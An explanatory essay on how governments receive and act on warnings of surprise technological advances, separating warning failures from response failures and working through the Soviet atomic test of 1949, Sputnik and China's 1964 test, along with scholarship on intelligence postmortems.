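# Warning failure or response failure: how governments judge and act on surprise technological advances, from the atomic bomb to AI

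## How a warning becomes a decision, and where the chain can break

Historians and intelligence scholars call an event a strategic surprise when it overturns what a government had assumed about a rival or the world. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 is the usual example. A technology can have the same effect, as when a rival state tests a weapon years before officials expected it, or a company releases a product they had thought it could not make. Technological examples range from the Soviet atomic test of 1949 to the artificial intelligence (AI) systems of 2026. Afterwards, legislators, journalists and official inquiries tend to ask whether the people in charge had no warning, or had one and failed to act.

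The distinction matters because the two failures need different remedies. In a warning failure, analysts misjudged the threat or judged it too late, or their assessment never reached decision-makers. The remedy is better intelligence. In a response failure, leaders received an adequate warning and had a useful action open to them but did not take it, so better intelligence would not fix the problem. Ikani (2025) points out in *Beyond the binary* that if analysts spot a threat and pass the warning up, and leaders then ignore it, calling the whole process a failure invites scapegoating and misdirected reform. Some surprises are neither kind of failure, because leaders receive a good warning and believe it but find that they have no realistic way to stop what is coming.

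### From evidence to action

A government turns evidence into action in six steps: collection, analysis, communication, receipt, decision and action. Collection can fail because an intelligence service looks in the wrong place. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, said that the agency missed the Arab uprisings of 2011 largely because it relied on a handful of strong leaders to explain what their own people were thinking (Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer, 2020, *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy*). Analysis can fail even when the evidence has been collected. Before the Tet Offensive of 1968, American analysts detected the communist build-up in Vietnam but did not expect a major attack during the Tet holiday.

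Ikani gives the intelligence agencies full marks for their analysis of the Russian hack of the Democratic National Committee, but it helped very little because communication broke down in the United States. The National Security Agency learned from Dutch intelligence that Russian hackers had got into the committee's network, and it told the FBI. In September 2015 an FBI agent rang the committee's switchboard, and the operator put him through to the general help desk because there was no cybersecurity team. The committee did not cooperate fully until June 2016. In July WikiLeaks published 20,000 emails.

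Whether a warning is received depends on receptivity, meaning how ready decision-makers are to hear, believe and use it. For months before Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers warned their EU colleagues about Russian intentions, but the colleagues attributed the warnings to hawkishness. Distrust of the messenger is one of many reasons why leaders discount warnings. Even when leaders accept a warning, they may fail to choose a response. The Obama administration took seriously the CIA's August 2016 briefing on Russia's campaign to interfere in the US election but, by the Senate intelligence committee's account, debated its options without really choosing one. Leaders also need enough time to act. When the last messages about a Japanese attack arrived on the morning of 7 December 1941, it may already have been too late to defend Pearl Harbor effectively.

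A break in the first three steps is a warning failure, and a break in the last two is a response failure if leaders could still have done something useful. Receipt, the step between them, is harder to classify because a leader who disbelieves a vague or badly argued warning has a better excuse than one who disbelieves a clear one.

### Strategic and tactical warning

Strategic warning is notice that a threat or capability is emerging, early enough to change policy or prepare. Tactical warning is notice of the time, place or form of a specific near-term event, such as a weapons test. A government can have strategic warning without tactical warning. Davis (2003), a researcher at the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, writes that before 11 September 2001 American officials heard clearly and often that a major al-Qaeda attack inside the country was increasingly likely, but no one could tell them when,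 where or how.

Davis thought tactical surprise was unavoidable in the long run because attackers, like defenders, learn from past attempts. He gives the example of a homeowner who cannot know when a burglar will come but can still install lights, locks and an alarm. The homeowner has to pay for them without knowing whether a burglar will ever come. Officials who act on strategic warning must also spend money without that certainty, relying on inference when they would prefer specifics. Davis nonetheless cites intelligence scholars' view that a prepared government with no notice of a particular attack limits the damage better than an unprepared one that gets notice.

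The attacks of 2001 also show how hard it is to agree on which step failed. Davis concluded from the public record that officials had received the strategic warning and believed it, but had not taken protective measures to match. Ikani, drawing on earlier research, describes leaders who had built their security policy around missile defence and were not receptive to warnings about terrorists. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, point to the legal and cultural barriers that kept intelligence agencies and domestic law enforcement from sharing information in time. This explanation mainly concerns the missing tactical warning, so it is compatible with either of the others. Davis and Ikani do seem to disagree about whether leaders believed the strategic warning, though Davis partly concedes Ikani's point when he reports the view that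 top officials accepted the threat "at one level" without committing to it. Davis was also writing for the CIA, which had an interest in finding that its warnings had been good, although he counts intelligence among the parts of government that failed.

### When a surprise counts as strategic

In a May 2026 paper for the Hoover Institution, a Stanford University research institute, Langan Riekhof and Lin define a strategic technological surprise as a technology-related development that significantly and unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain, and so requires a major response. A familiar technology can cause such a surprise when people put it to a new use. Hobbyists had flown cheap quadcopters for years before soldiers in Ukraine used them to spot artillery targets and drop grenades, and armies had to rethink how they protect their troops. A technology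 can also surprise governments by when it arrives, how fast it spreads or what remote consequences it has.

On their account, an advance counts as a surprise only if it surprises someone responsible for policy. Specialists may have expected it all along, as most AI researchers had when the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model shocked Washington in 2025.

Under the third part of the definition, a surprise is strategic only if it "requires" a major response. The two authors note that policymakers therefore help to determine whether a development is strategic by how they react, which makes calling it strategic "a somewhat discretionary decision". This makes cases harder to compare. A development that required a major response but never got one can still meet this part of the definition, but it is easy to overlook because no new agency or emergency programme marks the date. Lists of famous technological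 surprises therefore partly reflect which developments drew strong reactions.

### Scoring a warning by degree

Ikani objects to classifying warnings simply as successes or failures because most do well at one stage and badly at another. She grades them separately on three dimensions. The analytical dimension is how accurately and how early analysts understood the threat. The process dimension is whether the warning travelled through the organisation to people able to act. The political dimension is whether those people took it seriously and considered it on its merits, even if they then dismissed it on those merits.

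| Degree | Analytical | Process | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | Analysts judge the threat accurately | The warning reaches decision-makers clearly | They accept it and consider action, with time to avert, soften or deter the threat |
| Near success | Nearly complete, with small errors | Small delays, still in time | They understand it well enough and have effective options, but may doubt which is best |
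| Moderate success/failure | Incomplete or partly wrong | Delay or confusion narrows the options | Bias or low receptivity limits the options, yet some action follows |
| Significant failure | Incomplete, inaccurate or vague | Too late for the full range of options | Bias, competing interests or unclear responsibility allow only limited action |
| Complete failure | No meaningful warning in time | No timely or effective communication | They do not understand it, have no options or cannot agree; the response is late or absent |

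A warning can be a full success even if the event it predicts still happens. Ikani counts the American warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 as a success, because the agencies described the plan in detail and the Biden administration believed them. The United States also repeatedly warned the French and German governments, but they remained unconvinced, partly because they remembered the false intelligence on Iraq. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. Each government's chain therefore gets its own grade, even when the warning is the same.

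Doing better on one dimension can mean doing worse on another. Analysts who simplify a finding to win a minister's attention may lose accuracy, and in the 2016 case the wish to keep evidence secret delayed sharing it with the people under attack. Ikani counts a lack of policy options as a political failure, but under the terms defined above, a government with no useful action available has not committed a response failure.

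Ikani applies the scheme to COVID-19 in the United Kingdom. British officials had feared a pandemic for years, and in 2010 they placed a public health catastrophe in the top tier of national threats. But they planned for influenza. Their 2018 risk assessment rated the impact of pandemic flu at five out of five and that of newly identified infectious diseases at three. Influenza has a shorter contagious period than COVID-19, spreads less from people without symptoms, and already had antiviral treatments. Ikani grades the analysis a significant failure. She grades the process a complete failure: scientists had no structured way to advise ministers, a shared belief in managed spread went largely unchallenged, and departments did not pass on core data, although officials had learned the need to do so from Cygnus, a 2016 pandemic exercise. She grades the politics a significant failure because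 ministers worried about the economy and the public's reaction to lockdowns and acted late.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, published in November 2025 after Ikani's article, allows more exact dating. Heather Hallett, the inquiry's chair, found that the warning signs were there once scientific advisers knew that the virus had spread from China and was causing far more serious illness there than official figures showed. She called February 2020 "a lost month". The prime minister did not chair a meeting of COBRA, the government's emergency committee, until March, according to The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine. *Covid Inquiry* (Dunton, 2025) reports the finding that the failure to act sooner could have led to more than 20,000 deaths. This is a counterfactual estimate, but it suggests that useful action was possible.

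On this evidence, the years of planning for the wrong disease look like a warning failure, and February 2020 looks much more like a response failure. The distinction is still unclear, because Hallett also found that governments had relied on misleading assurances about how well prepared the country was. Ikani's grades are also debatable, because she puts groupthink about managed spread under process, and another scholar could just as easily put it under analysis or politics and reach different grades from the same records.

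### What a fair postmortem asks

A postmortem is an inquiry after a surprise into who knew what, when they knew it, and what they did with it. Davis (2002), in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, notes that agency leaders, congressional committees and outside bodies have all written postmortems about the CIA, in growing numbers from the 1990s. Ikani and colleagues set out what a postmortem should measure, based on more than 170 interviews and six crises from Rwanda in 1994 to the rise of Islamic State in 2014.

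They first define surprise as a state of mind in which people recognise that important events contradict what they had believed. Surprise varies in dissonance, scope and spread. Dissonance is greater when nobody had considered a threat than when officials thought it possible but unlikely. Scope depends on whether a government misjudges everything about the threat or only some of its features. Spread depends on whether the surprise affects the entire government or just some analysts and ministers. Preparedness is separate from surprise. A government can be completely surprised and still cope well, because the same troops and emergency crews serve in many kinds of crisis.

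Six performance criteria come next, three for analysts and three for decision-makers. Analysts should be accurate, timely and convincing. The last is more than a matter of style, because wording affects what readers understand. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, planners wrote of a "fair chance" of success, meaning odds of about one in three, but readers took it to mean that success was likely. Decision-makers should give warnings due attention and priority, be open to unwelcome claims, and accept well-founded analysis. Accepting a claim about a threat still leaves them free to decide what to do about it. They may also reject a claim from a source with a known bias, but Ikani and colleagues would hold them to account for disbelieving good intelligence out of laziness, denial or wishful thinking.

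Three factors can make the verdict more lenient or harsher. The first is the difficulty of diagnosis, which is greater when events break sharply with the past, move fast, or involve deception. Experts knew for years that Tunisia and Egypt were volatile, but no one could have forecast what would follow when one man set himself on fire in December 2010. The second is capacity. Many European countries had let their numbers of Russian speakers and Russia specialists fall before 2014. The third is the political environment. In 2014, EU governments were also dealing with the eurozone crisis and the aftermath of the Arab uprisings.

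Anyone conducting a postmortem has to contend with hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overrate how predictable it was and to remember their own expectations as closer to it than they were. Before the event, the important report is mixed in with a great many others that point elsewhere or to nothing in particular. Investigators already know which one mattered, so the officials who did not pick it out look careless. In October 2013 the EU's delegation in Moscow warned that Russia might use Crimea to retaliate against Ukraine, which now looks like foresight. Yet only 14 per cent of the 905 international relations scholars polled on the eve of Russia's intervention thought it likely.

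People may remember their own surprise in self-serving ways. Ikani and colleagues observe that analysts may understate how surprised they were, since surprise suggests professional failure, while decision-makers may exaggerate theirs to excuse inaction. Institutions have similar incentives. Langan Riekhof and Lin argue that fixating on warning failures lets policymakers escape blame for not preparing. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) describe an intelligence community that is blamed for both misses and false alarms, in a game of "accountability ping-pong" that rewards symbolic reform.

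Flawed methods also distort explanations of intelligence failure. Jervis (2022) argued in *Why postmortems fail* that political pressure and psychological bias together usually lead investigators into flawed social science. In *Roundtable 10-15*, a scholarly discussion of intelligence failure, he identified one such flaw, that almost all studies look only at failures. If analysts also quarrelled and leaders were also distracted before the warnings that worked, quarrels and distraction cannot by themselves explain why other warnings failed.

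An investigator therefore has to establish what an able analyst could have known from the evidence of the time, and what leaders could have done with that knowledge in the weeks or years they had. The second task is harder, because it means reasoning about events that never happened. For the cases from 1949 onwards, the work comes down to these questions:

1. Who was surprised, and by what: the capability itself, its timing, or the use somebody made of it?
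2. Did the government have strategic warning, tactical warning, both or neither?
3. What could a competent analyst have concluded from the evidence then available, false leads included?
4. Did that conclusion reach someone with the power to act, and with how much time to spare?
5. Did that person believe it, and if not, was there a good reason?
6. What could the government have done, at what cost, and what did it do?

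## 1949 to 1964: the Soviet bomb, Sputnik and the Chinese test

### The Soviet bomb, August 1949

On 6 July 1948 Rear Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the director of the CIA, sent President Harry Truman a two-page assessment of how close the Soviet Union was to an atomic bomb. The assessment, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), gave mid-1950 as the earliest date at which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949, about ten months before the first date and nearly four years before the second.

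Langan Riekhof and Lin cite this memorandum for their claim that the test came at least five years earlier than intelligence estimates had anticipated, but it does not support that figure. Five years after the test is August 1954, more than a year after the later of Hillenkoetter's two dates. History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (2019) gives a range of one to four years, which is much closer. Langan Riekhof and Lin's wider point, that the timing of the bomb was the surprise, still holds.

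The memorandum was one of a series of estimates. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traced them back to 1946. Burr (2009) added two from the summer of 1949 in his introduction to a collection of declassified documents on the test.

| Date of estimate | When analysts expected a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | Some time between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 at the very earliest |
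| 15 December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| 6 July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 13 July 1949 | The same, or mid-1951 at the earliest if the Soviets had only one method of making bomb fuel |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 20 September 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 |

The last of these is dated three weeks after the explosion. Its drafters, in the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates, evidently did not know that other parts of the government were already analysing the debris. Steury observes that three years of work had made the projections more precise but less accurate.

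The failure occurred at the analysis stage. Hillenkoetter's memorandum went to the president, the armed services, the State Department and the congressional committee on atomic energy. The intelligence staffs of State, the Army and the Air Force had agreed with it, as had the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme. Leaders received a clear estimate and had no obvious reason to doubt it.

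CIA analysts had based their forecast on uranium supply. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which reactors make from uranium, so the supply of ore limits how fast a country can build one. The United States and Britain had bought up the rich ores outside the Soviet Union, some more than half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only one or two per cent. The analysts estimated Soviet reserves from pre-war geological surveys and concluded that the shortage would hold the programme back. By 1946 the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals, but the analysts had no direct evidence of this.

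They did have indirect evidence. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his plant had begun making distilled calcium pure enough to separate uranium metal from its ore. By January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. In July 1947 a source supplied shipping papers for three rail cars of the calcium bound for Elektrostal, the town near Moscow where captured German specialists were producing uranium. Wartime aerial photographs confirmed the engineer's description of the plant. So much calcium implied production of up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, far more than the estimated reserves could supply.

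Burr writes that the estimating office failed to consider this information, but a CIA report quoted by Steury suggests that analysts made the worse mistake of considering it and dismissing it. The report's drafters noted in June 1947 that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but argued that the reactors could not be real because the known ore would not support them. They gave the weaker evidence about ore more weight than the stronger evidence from the calcium. A year later the agency raised its figure for Soviet uranium, and in the July 1948 memorandum CIA analysts accordingly increased the number of bombs they expected the Soviets to have by 1955, but did not change the date by which they expected the first one.

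The June 1947 report also shows where the early date came from. Its drafters believed that the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans had first run in December 1942. The Americans took another two years and seven months to reach their first test. Adding the same interval to June 1947 gave January 1950, which the drafters called the "absolute lower limit" in the worst case. This worst case assumed that the Soviets would only match the American pace, but they had advantages that the Americans had lacked. They knew that a bomb would work, had spies inside the American project, and could read its official history, published in 1945. Burr estimates that the espionage saved the Soviets a year or two, enough by itself to account for the ten months by which the test preceded the earliest date. The CIA's analysts believed until at least 1950 that the spying had not helped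 the Soviets.

Steury also argues that the analysts should have paid more attention to the German scientists working for the Soviets. This part of his case is weak, because it relies on the claim that Germany was on the verge of a bomb in 1945, and Germany was nowhere near one. Better evidence of inattention is his finding that the office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 and devoted none of them to the Soviet bomb. It spent its time on Berlin and the Italian elections.

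### How an aircraft found the test

While the estimators still expected the first Soviet bomb in 1953, the Air Force was sampling the air for radioactive dust from nuclear tests. Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, had ordered it in September 1947 to build a system for detecting foreign nuclear explosions, and a partial network was in routine operation by the spring of 1949. On 3 September 1949 a WB-29 weather aircraft flew from Misawa in Japan to Alaska with filters that trap radioactive particles, and technicians found traces on them. This was the system's 112th alert, and the first 111 had been caused by natural events such as earthquakes.

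Officials were cautious at first. The CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949), dated 9 September, listed an atomic explosion in Asia as one possible cause of the contamination, along with volcanoes and gases from the American plutonium plant at Hanford. Then British aircraft sampled the same air mass north of Scotland, the Navy found debris in rainwater, and two laboratories independently analysed the particles. They established that the device was a plutonium bomb and dated the explosion to the last days of August. Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, still refused at first to believe it. Truman announced the explosion on 23 September.

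The detection lag, meaning the time between a capability first existing and its discovery, was therefore five days to the first sample and 25 to the public announcement. The announcement shocked the Soviet leadership, who had not known that anyone could detect a test from so far away. But the filters could only catch debris from a bomb that had already exploded, so they allowed Truman to learn of the test soon afterwards but gave him no warning of it.

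Hillenkoetter appeared before the congressional committee on atomic energy on 17 October. He told its members that he did not think "we were taken by surprise", because the error was only a few months. Brien McMahon, the chairman, responded by reading out the mid-1953 date. Hillenkoetter was measuring the error from the earliest date in the estimate and McMahon from the most probable one, but the bomb had arrived before even the earliest date the CIA thought remotely possible.

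### Would a single chief have done better?

During the Second World War American intelligence correctly concluded that Germany would not have an atomic bomb in time to use it. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, the dissertation behind his 2019 book *The Nuclear Spies*, asks why the same country failed so badly on the Soviet bomb a few years later. He attributes the failure largely to how atomic intelligence was organised. From 1943 General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, controlled all of it. He had his own scientists to interpret the reports, and a unit called Alsos followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for German physicists and their papers. The president also trusted him, so when Alsos found that the Germans were years behind, leaders believed it. After the war the government broke up this organisation and scattered its staff. Collection became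 piecemeal, and analysts filled the gaps by drawing on American and German experience. Houghton calls decentralisation an immensely significant factor in the failure, "if not the decisive factor". He argues that the underlying cause was that Americans, who feared German science, looked down on Soviet science and so saw no urgent need to rebuild what Groves had made.

*Book Review Roundtable* (Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues) found the book's history valuable but its main argument unconvincing. Timothy McDonnell pointed out that the Americans became sure about Germany only after they had invaded it and could question its scientists. No mission like Alsos could have done that in Stalin's Soviet Union, whoever was in charge. Joshua Rovner doubted that the wartime effort was such a triumph, because Groves and his staff had repeatedly played down signs that Germany had no serious programme.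 They took it for a trick when German physicists published freely on subjects that the Americans censored, though such a mistake did little harm in a total war.

Rovner's main objection is that centralisation could have helped in 1949 only if someone in the government had a better estimate that never reached the right officials, and he finds no sign of one in Houghton's evidence. Without one, a stronger chief would have given the wrong estimate more authority. Several scientists and diplomats outside the government had correctly said in 1945 that the Soviets could have a bomb by 1949, but officials distrusted them, partly because many wanted international control of atomic energy. Nancy Gallagher goes further and argues that Groves and his allies deliberately pushed them out because the prospect of a long American monopoly helped their case for competing with the Soviets.

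The reviewers' argument is stronger, though Rovner overstates one point, since the calcium reports show that better evidence did exist inside the government. But the analysts who rejected that evidence had seen it, and changing the chain of command would not have altered their view of Soviet geology. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee relied on the same supposed shortage of uranium and forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951. Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, reached a similar diagnosis within a week of Truman's announcement, when he complained to Hillenkoetter of an "almost total failure" and traced it to uranium estimates based entirely on geological reasoning.

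### From the test to the hydrogen bomb

In January 1950 Truman decided to develop the hydrogen bomb, a weapon that could be hundreds of times as destructive as an atomic bomb. Accounts differ on whether the Soviet test contributed to this decision. Langan Riekhof and Lin call the test one of several influences on the American move towards thermonuclear weapons, while McDonnell denies that it contributed. In July 1949, before the test, Truman had ordered a study of expanding the atomic programme. When officials reported in October, they described the expansion as a projection of earlier plans rather than a response to the Soviet test.

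McDonnell's evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. The October report dealt with producing more atomic bombs, not building a hydrogen bomb, and its drafters said that the Soviet explosion made the programme more urgent. McDonnell also accepts that Truman gave special weight to the possibility of a Soviet hydrogen bomb, which must have seemed more likely after the August 1949 test. The test probably sped up a decision that the government was already leaning towards.

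Truman had an alternative to a rapid hydrogen bomb programme. Most of the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers opposed such a programme, and two of them, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, proposed that both countries promise not to test a hydrogen bomb. Each could check on the other from a distance, much as the Air Force had just done. According to Gallagher, the administration never seriously considered this. The advisers correctly predicted that the Soviets would catch up faster than they had with the atomic bomb. The first American thermonuclear test took place in November 1952 and the first Soviet one nine months later, whereas the gap for the atomic bomb had been four years. The 1949 Soviet atomic test also helped prompt NSC 68, the April 1950 policy paper whose drafters called for a huge increase in military spending.

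A correct estimate in 1948 might not have changed much, because the United States had no acceptable way to stop the Soviet programme. Gallagher argues that the error did its damage earlier, in 1946. Truman let the financier Bernard Baruch present the US plan for international control of atomic energy at the United Nations, and Baruch, who thought the American nuclear monopoly would last, attached terms that the Soviets were bound to reject. That damage is uncertain too, since even the people who drafted the original, more generous plan thought it was unlikely to succeed.

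### Sputnik, October 1957

Americans attributed the 1949 test to spies, captured Germans, or a Soviet willingness to use slave labour and skip safety measures. Some of this was true, but Houghton argues that these explanations let Americans keep their low opinion of Soviet science until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Langan Riekhof and Lin likewise say that the launch surprised the United States because a seemingly backward country had launched a satellite first. That is a fair account of the public's reaction, but the government knew a good deal more than the public did.

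In the summer of 1955, the United States and the Soviet Union both announced plans to launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a research programme that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958. A few months earlier, Eisenhower's advisers had told him in policy paper NSC 5520 that the first country to orbit a satellite would gain considerable prestige and that foreigners would connect the launch with long-range missiles. In December 1955, US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets could launch a satellite by 1958. In March 1957 they moved the date up to 1957 and said that Moscow would probably make a major effort to be first. These estimates became more accurate as the launch approached, whereas estimates of when the Soviets would have an atomic bomb had become less accurate as the test approached.

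Eisenhower had strategic warning of the launch and of its likely effect on opinion, though no firm date. At a press conference on 9 October he said that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". Many Americans were more worried. They had paid little attention to the announcements of 1955, but now they could pick up a Soviet transmitter on a radio as it passed overhead. The Soviets had also claimed a successful intercontinental missile test in August, and a rocket that could lift a satellite could plausibly carry a warhead to Chicago. In November a Senate subcommittee under Lyndon Johnson opened hearings on why the country had fallen behind.

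On 8 October Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, told Eisenhower that an Army Redstone rocket could have put up a satellite a year or more earlier, ahead of Sputnik. The administration had chosen a separate Navy project, Vanguard, partly to keep a scientific satellite apart from military missiles. Judged by prestige, this looks like a response failure, because officials had good warning and a usable rocket but held the rocket back. But the administration also wanted to fly reconnaissance satellites over Soviet territory one day, so it needed other countries to accept that satellites could cross borders. Quarles suggested that the Soviets had unintentionally helped the United States by setting that precedent. By that measure the delay did no harm, although nobody had prepared the public for how it would look if the Soviets launched first.

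The political reaction forced a larger response than Eisenhower thought the satellite deserved. In November he made James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, his full-time science adviser. In February 1958 the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which could pay for ambitious military research, at first mainly in space and missile defence, without waiting for the Army, Navy and Air Force to agree on which of them would control it. Congress created the civilian space agency NASA in July and voted money for science and language teaching in September. Killian's appointment also corrected one of the faults of the 1940s. Military leaders and weapons scientists had been telling Eisenhower that the Soviets would never accept inspections strict enough for arms control. Killian's committee found that remote sensors and a few inspections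 could verify a ban on nuclear tests, and as Jackson and colleagues recount, Eisenhower then opened the talks that led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

Analysts, meanwhile, overcorrected. In 1957 and 1958 they estimated that the Soviets could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles in the early 1960s, and politicians including John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour. In September 1961, using photographs from the first reconnaissance satellites, the agencies cut their estimate of launchers then in place to between 10 and 25, which was still too high. The Air Force had made a similar error after the Soviet atomic test. In October 1949 its intelligence staff judged that the Soviets could deliver atomic bombs to the north-western United States, but Burr notes that the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons even at the end of 1951.

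The two errors had different sources. Before 1949 analysts estimated the upper limit of Soviet bomb output from the supply of a raw material, which they had measured badly. After Sputnik they projected how many missiles Soviet factories could build if Moscow chose to, and Nikita Khrushchev's boasts encouraged them to think it had. Neither method measured what the factories were actually producing. Hansen (2011), in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, credits the quarrels over the supposed missile gap and an earlier bomber gap with pushing the government to develop the U-2 spy plane and then satellites. The U-2 was already flying in 1956, so only the bomber scare could have helped to produce it.

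### The Chinese test, October 1964

Those cameras gave American leaders a much better view of China, the next country to test. Kennedy feared that the number of nuclear powers might grow from four to ten by 1970 and to 15 or 20 by 1975, and he worried about China more than any other candidate. In December 1960 the agencies had judged that China would most probably test a bomb in 1963, but perhaps as early as 1962 or as late as 1964, which is when it did.

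The most important estimate came on 26 August 1964. From new overhead photographs, analysts concluded that a suspicious installation at Lop Nor, in western China, was a nuclear test site that could be ready in about two months. But they thought China would probably not test until after the end of the year, because they did not believe it had enough bomb fuel. China exploded a device there on 16 October, 51 days after the estimate. The debris showed that the device had used enriched uranium. The Americans had expected plutonium and had underestimated China's progress in enriching uranium. Analysts were wrong about the fuel in 1964, as they had been in 1949, but this time they had found the test site and told their readers plainly that an earlier test was possible.

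Leaders prepared for the earlier date. On 29 September Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, announced that China might explode its first device in the near future and that the United States would detect the explosion and make it public. He wanted to keep Beijing from causing a shock like Sputnik. When the test came 17 days later, President Johnson could say truthfully that it had not surprised his government. Rusk's announcement was easy to make, and Eisenhower could have done something similar in 1957.

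Officials had spent more than a year considering whether to stop the test. In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. Officials also looked at air strikes and at sabotage by agents from Taiwan. In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against an attack except as part of a war that China had started. He expected a Chinese bomb to make little difference to the military balance, and thought that an unprovoked strike would do serious political damage. American planners might also have missed important plants, and China could rebuild any that an attack destroyed.

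On 15 September Rusk, the defense secretary Robert McNamara, the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy and the CIA director John McCone met to settle the question. They opposed an unprovoked American attack and preferred to let the test go ahead. They left open the possibility of joint action with the Soviets, and President Johnson approved an approach to Moscow. Ten days later Bundy raised the subject with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, who took a Chinese bomb for granted and gave it little importance.

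The warning largely worked, and leaders who believed it decided against prevention. Whether they decided well depends on how much harm one thinks a Chinese bomb could do. Planners sometimes speak of an action threshold, the probability of a threat above which acting is expected to do less harm than not acting. Robert Johnson's argument implies that there was no such threshold in this case. If a strike would do more harm than the bomb, even certainty that the bomb was coming would not justify the strike. Kennedy had thought the danger much greater, and on his view a strike could have been justified.

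The test did lead Johnson to act on the broader danger that more countries would get the bomb. In November 1964 he asked Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, to lead a committee on how to prevent this. The committee reported in January 1965 and urged a much stronger effort, including a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

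## 1962 to 1982: why leaders do not act on warnings

President Johnson's advisers believed the warning about China's bomb and had reasons for letting the test go ahead. Between 1962 and 1982, scholars were more puzzled by governments that had evidence of a coming attack and did nothing useful with it. They developed a theory to explain this, based almost entirely on cases of military attack. They disagreed about who was usually at fault, the analysts who misread the evidence or the leaders who would not believe it.

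### Signals and noise

The theory began with *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), by the American historian Roberta Wohlstetter. According to Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS, 2025), she blamed the disaster on a lack of concrete warnings and a failure to tell signals from noise. Signals are evidence of the coming attack, and noise is all the other material that reaches analysts at the same time, some of it false and much of it true but unrelated. Intelligence services receive thousands of reports before an attack, and INSS (2024) agrees with Wohlstetter that people can separate signals from noise only in retrospect.

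The same evidence can fit several explanations. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) gives examples from Pearl Harbor. On 27 November 1941 the US Navy warned its commanders that Japan might make a sudden move "in any direction", but naval analysts in Hawaii expected an attack on British Malaya. The Japanese carriers stopped using their radios while stations on land sent false radio traffic, and Edward Layton, a naval intelligence officer, assumed that the carriers were still in home waters. At 7:02 on the morning of the attack, radar operators on Oahu reported approaching aircraft, and the officer on duty told them that these were American bombers arriving from the mainland. Each mistake was understandable. A silent carrier, for example, might be in port or crossing the Pacific under orders not to transmit.

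Noise explains only part of the failure. In December 1940 Rear Admiral Claude Bloch, who commanded the naval forces in Hawaii, told his superiors that Japan's first attack would probably be an air strike on Pearl Harbor. The Navy also knew that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes but did not tell Army intelligence in Hawaii. More skill in sorting reports would not have fixed that failure of communication.

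Wohlstetter's argument makes surprise look mostly like a warning failure, but better collection may not fix it, because collecting more signals also brings in more noise.

### The leader who hears and does not believe

Historians who studied other attacks found that warnings were less often obscured by noise and more often neglected. INSS cites three cases in which reliable warning had existed: the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, the Chinese attack in Korea in 1950, and the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in October 1973 (the Yom Kippur War). The American political scientist Richard Betts drew on such cases in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) to argue that the major failures came mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often dismissed correct estimates, and not from analysts who missed the relevant data.

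Betts also thought that nobody could separate an intelligence failure from a policy failure, because analysts and leaders influence each other's work instead of working in sequence. This is a serious objection to sorting surprises into warning failures and response failures. It is strongest at the step where a leader receives a warning, because the leader's existing beliefs affect what analysts look for and how firmly they state their conclusions. It is weaker where the record plainly shows that no estimate existed, or that a clear one reached a leader who believed it.

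Betts argued that organisational reform could not solve the problem because many causes of error were dilemmas. Senate investigators criticised officials for reading the latest raw reports instead of finished analyses, a habit that had contributed to an intelligence failure over Cyprus in 1974. But before the Yom Kippur War in October 1973, officials had largely made the opposite mistake, setting aside raw signs of war because the finished analyses played down the possibility. A rule that corrected one of these habits would have encouraged the other. After the war, Israelis proposed six reforms, including a central evaluation unit and a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister. Betts noted that each had an American counterpart, yet American intelligence had also failed to foresee the war.

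Time is another constraint. Betts, who was briefly a junior staff member at the National Security Council, never had time there to read all the analyses relevant to his work, and a president has even less time. Giving rival views a proper hearing takes time too, and it strengthens wrong arguments along with right ones. According to *Enemies of Intelligence*, the CIA's 2007 review of his later book of that name, Betts remained critical of people who think that better analytic procedures can prevent failures.

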